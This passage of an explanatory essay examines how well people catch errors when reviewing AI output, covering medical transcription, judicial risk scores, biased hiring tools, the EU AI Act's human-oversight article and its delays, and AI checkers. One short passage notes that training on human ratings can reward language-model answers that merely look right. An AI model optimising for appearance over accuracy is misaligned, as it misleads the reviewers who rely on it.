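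Showing reviewers where to look doesn't reliably solve this. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional post-editors correct translations in two language directions, with likely errors highlighted in different ways. How much the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. The effects of human-made and automatic highlights differed only modestly, so more accurate highlighting may not improve editing much.

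### Decisions about people

A judge who sees an algorithm's risk score for a defendant has nothing like a recording to check it against, because nobody knows yet whether the defendant will reoffend. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody will find out what they would have done if released. Hiring has the same problem, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

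*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges given one such tool followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. This isn't evidence of either blind trust or good oversight, since the judges may have agreed with many of the recommendations they followed and may have been wrong to depart from the others.

The same review describes research from 2025 in which some judges did better than the algorithm. A model with additional information predicted those judges' decisions better, but the weaker judges' decisions worse. The better judges may therefore have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Such facts partly make up for the missing recording, but a judge has to know which ones matter.

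Reviewers can also spoil a good recommendation. In an experiment from 2019 that *Man and machine* describes, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The formula therefore needs another term:

errors that remain = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate) + errors the reviewer adds

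Transcriptionists add few errors, so the extra term hardly matters for them. For judges, it can outweigh the errors they catch.

Fairness is another reason to have a person review AI output, since an accurate algorithm can still treat a group unfairly. But reviewers may copy the unfairness. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people working without AI chose job candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they had recommendations from a racially biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

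*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes another hiring study, in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI. When they used a higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The danger is the same in the hospital example, where better drafts come with weaker checking.

### Laws that rely on human review

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes recruitment systems and safety components of regulated products. The European Commission reproduces the text in *Article 14*, a page of its online guide to the Act. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

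Awareness is a weak protection, since faulty suggestions misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 doesn't specify a minimum catch rate or how much time an overseer should have. It requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, border control, migration or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

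Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it as follows:

| AI system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

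A company that buys a recruitment tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14. The same regulation weakened a related training duty. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Developers who follow such standards can presume they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the Act are more cosmetic than real and have only bought time. Regulators could use that time to find out how many errors overseers catch, which they will need to know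 to judge whether oversight is "effective".

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is also becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, both in the White House's policy framework and in new state laws.

Under some laws, a reviewer's involvement changes which rules apply. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated text, but The Decoder reports that this apparently doesn't cover text that a person has reviewed or edited. This gives an organisation that wants to avoid the label a reason to have someone review the text, but not necessarily to make sure the review is good.

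### Can a duty to review make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people can't reliably do what the policies required of them. If so, Green argues, the policies create "a false sense of security". An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that someone will check it, then blame that person when it causes harm.

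Green proposes that a government agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone.

Trained transcriptionists with a good source removed 91 percent of the significant errors, so Green's pessimism doesn't apply to every kind of review. But Green was writing about government decisions, which usually lack such a source. Green's demand for evidence also seems practical, at least for text, since Zhou's team needed only 217 notes to find a large difference between the errors transcriptionists removed and those that remained. If an agency can't run a similar test because nobody can tell which outputs are wrong, it has no good basis for promising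 that a reviewer will catch the errors.

One reply to Green is that review does more than catch errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that a human overseer can be held liable, whereas an AI system can't. Liability gives victims a way to get compensation and deters carelessness. An overseer can also take account of personal circumstances that a fixed rule ignores, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings.

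Review can also help a team learn. Agarwal and colleagues note that programmers use code review to share knowledge and train newcomers, and some programmers worry that teams will stop understanding their own code if they stop reviewing it. A team could learn even from a review that found no errors.

These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't make the output more accurate unless that person can find the errors. Deterrence works only on people who could have done better, so it can't make a physician check the text against a recording they never had.

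Corrêa and colleagues also think the AI Act only partly delivers the benefits they describe. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between developers and the organisations that use AI, and they find no provisions in it on oversight by the organisation as a whole or on how long human oversight should last.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Speech recognition errors are mostly accidental and local. The software gets a word wrong, and the editor can correct it without changing the next sentence. An AI-written legal argument or treatment plan may rest on a bad assumption even if no sentence in it is false, so a reviewer who checks it line by line could approve every line. Developers also train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward answers that merely look right. Speech recognition training had no comparable incentive.

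For this kind of output, the 91 percent figure is probably too optimistic. The physicians' results may be a better guide, because physicians also had to judge plausible text without an independent source. But they knew the patient and the subject, whereas people increasingly use AI for work they couldn't do themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and one of them checked an AI reviewer's criticisms by asking another AI tool, Claude Code.

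That scientist's solution may become normal, because AI checkers don't get tired and can read things people skip. Several of the scientists were impressed that the AI reviewers had inspected the code behind a paper. One wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code". The AI had found a problem in the code that, if real, meant the paper's core data were wrong.

An AI checker's performance still depends on the information it has about the task. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments on sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug in every run. When a bug required knowledge of a particular field, four models' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model. In one function, the AI missed the planted bug in all five runs, flagged a different issue and labeled the code correct.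 The experiments are tiny, and newer models may do better. But no checker can apply an unwritten rule unless someone supplies it, just as GPT-5 couldn't recover a misheard number without the audio.

Projects seem to get different results from AI reviewers than from people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45 percent of agent-written changes that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. A good reviewer should block bad changes, and people may choose to review the more promising ones, so these figures don't show which reviewers catch more problems. However, among 98 AI-reviewed changes that projects closed without merging, 60 percent had reviews in which at most 30 percent of the AI's comments were worth acting on.

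Pairing a person with an AI checker helps only if they miss different errors. If each catches 80 percent and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of the errors remain. If they miss the same ones, 20 percent remain, the same as with one check. Two similar AI models may well miss the same errors. A person with access to the source is more likely to find what an AI checker without it has missed.

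If AI checkers become better than people at finding errors, people could still audit them by checking a random sample of drafts against the source and calculating the share of errors the AI caught. To estimate a catch rate of about 90 percent to within three percentage points, auditors would need around 385 known errors. If the drafts had a quarter as many significant errors per word as the 2016 notes, auditors would have to find every significant error in about 360,000 words, or roughly 700 notes of average length.
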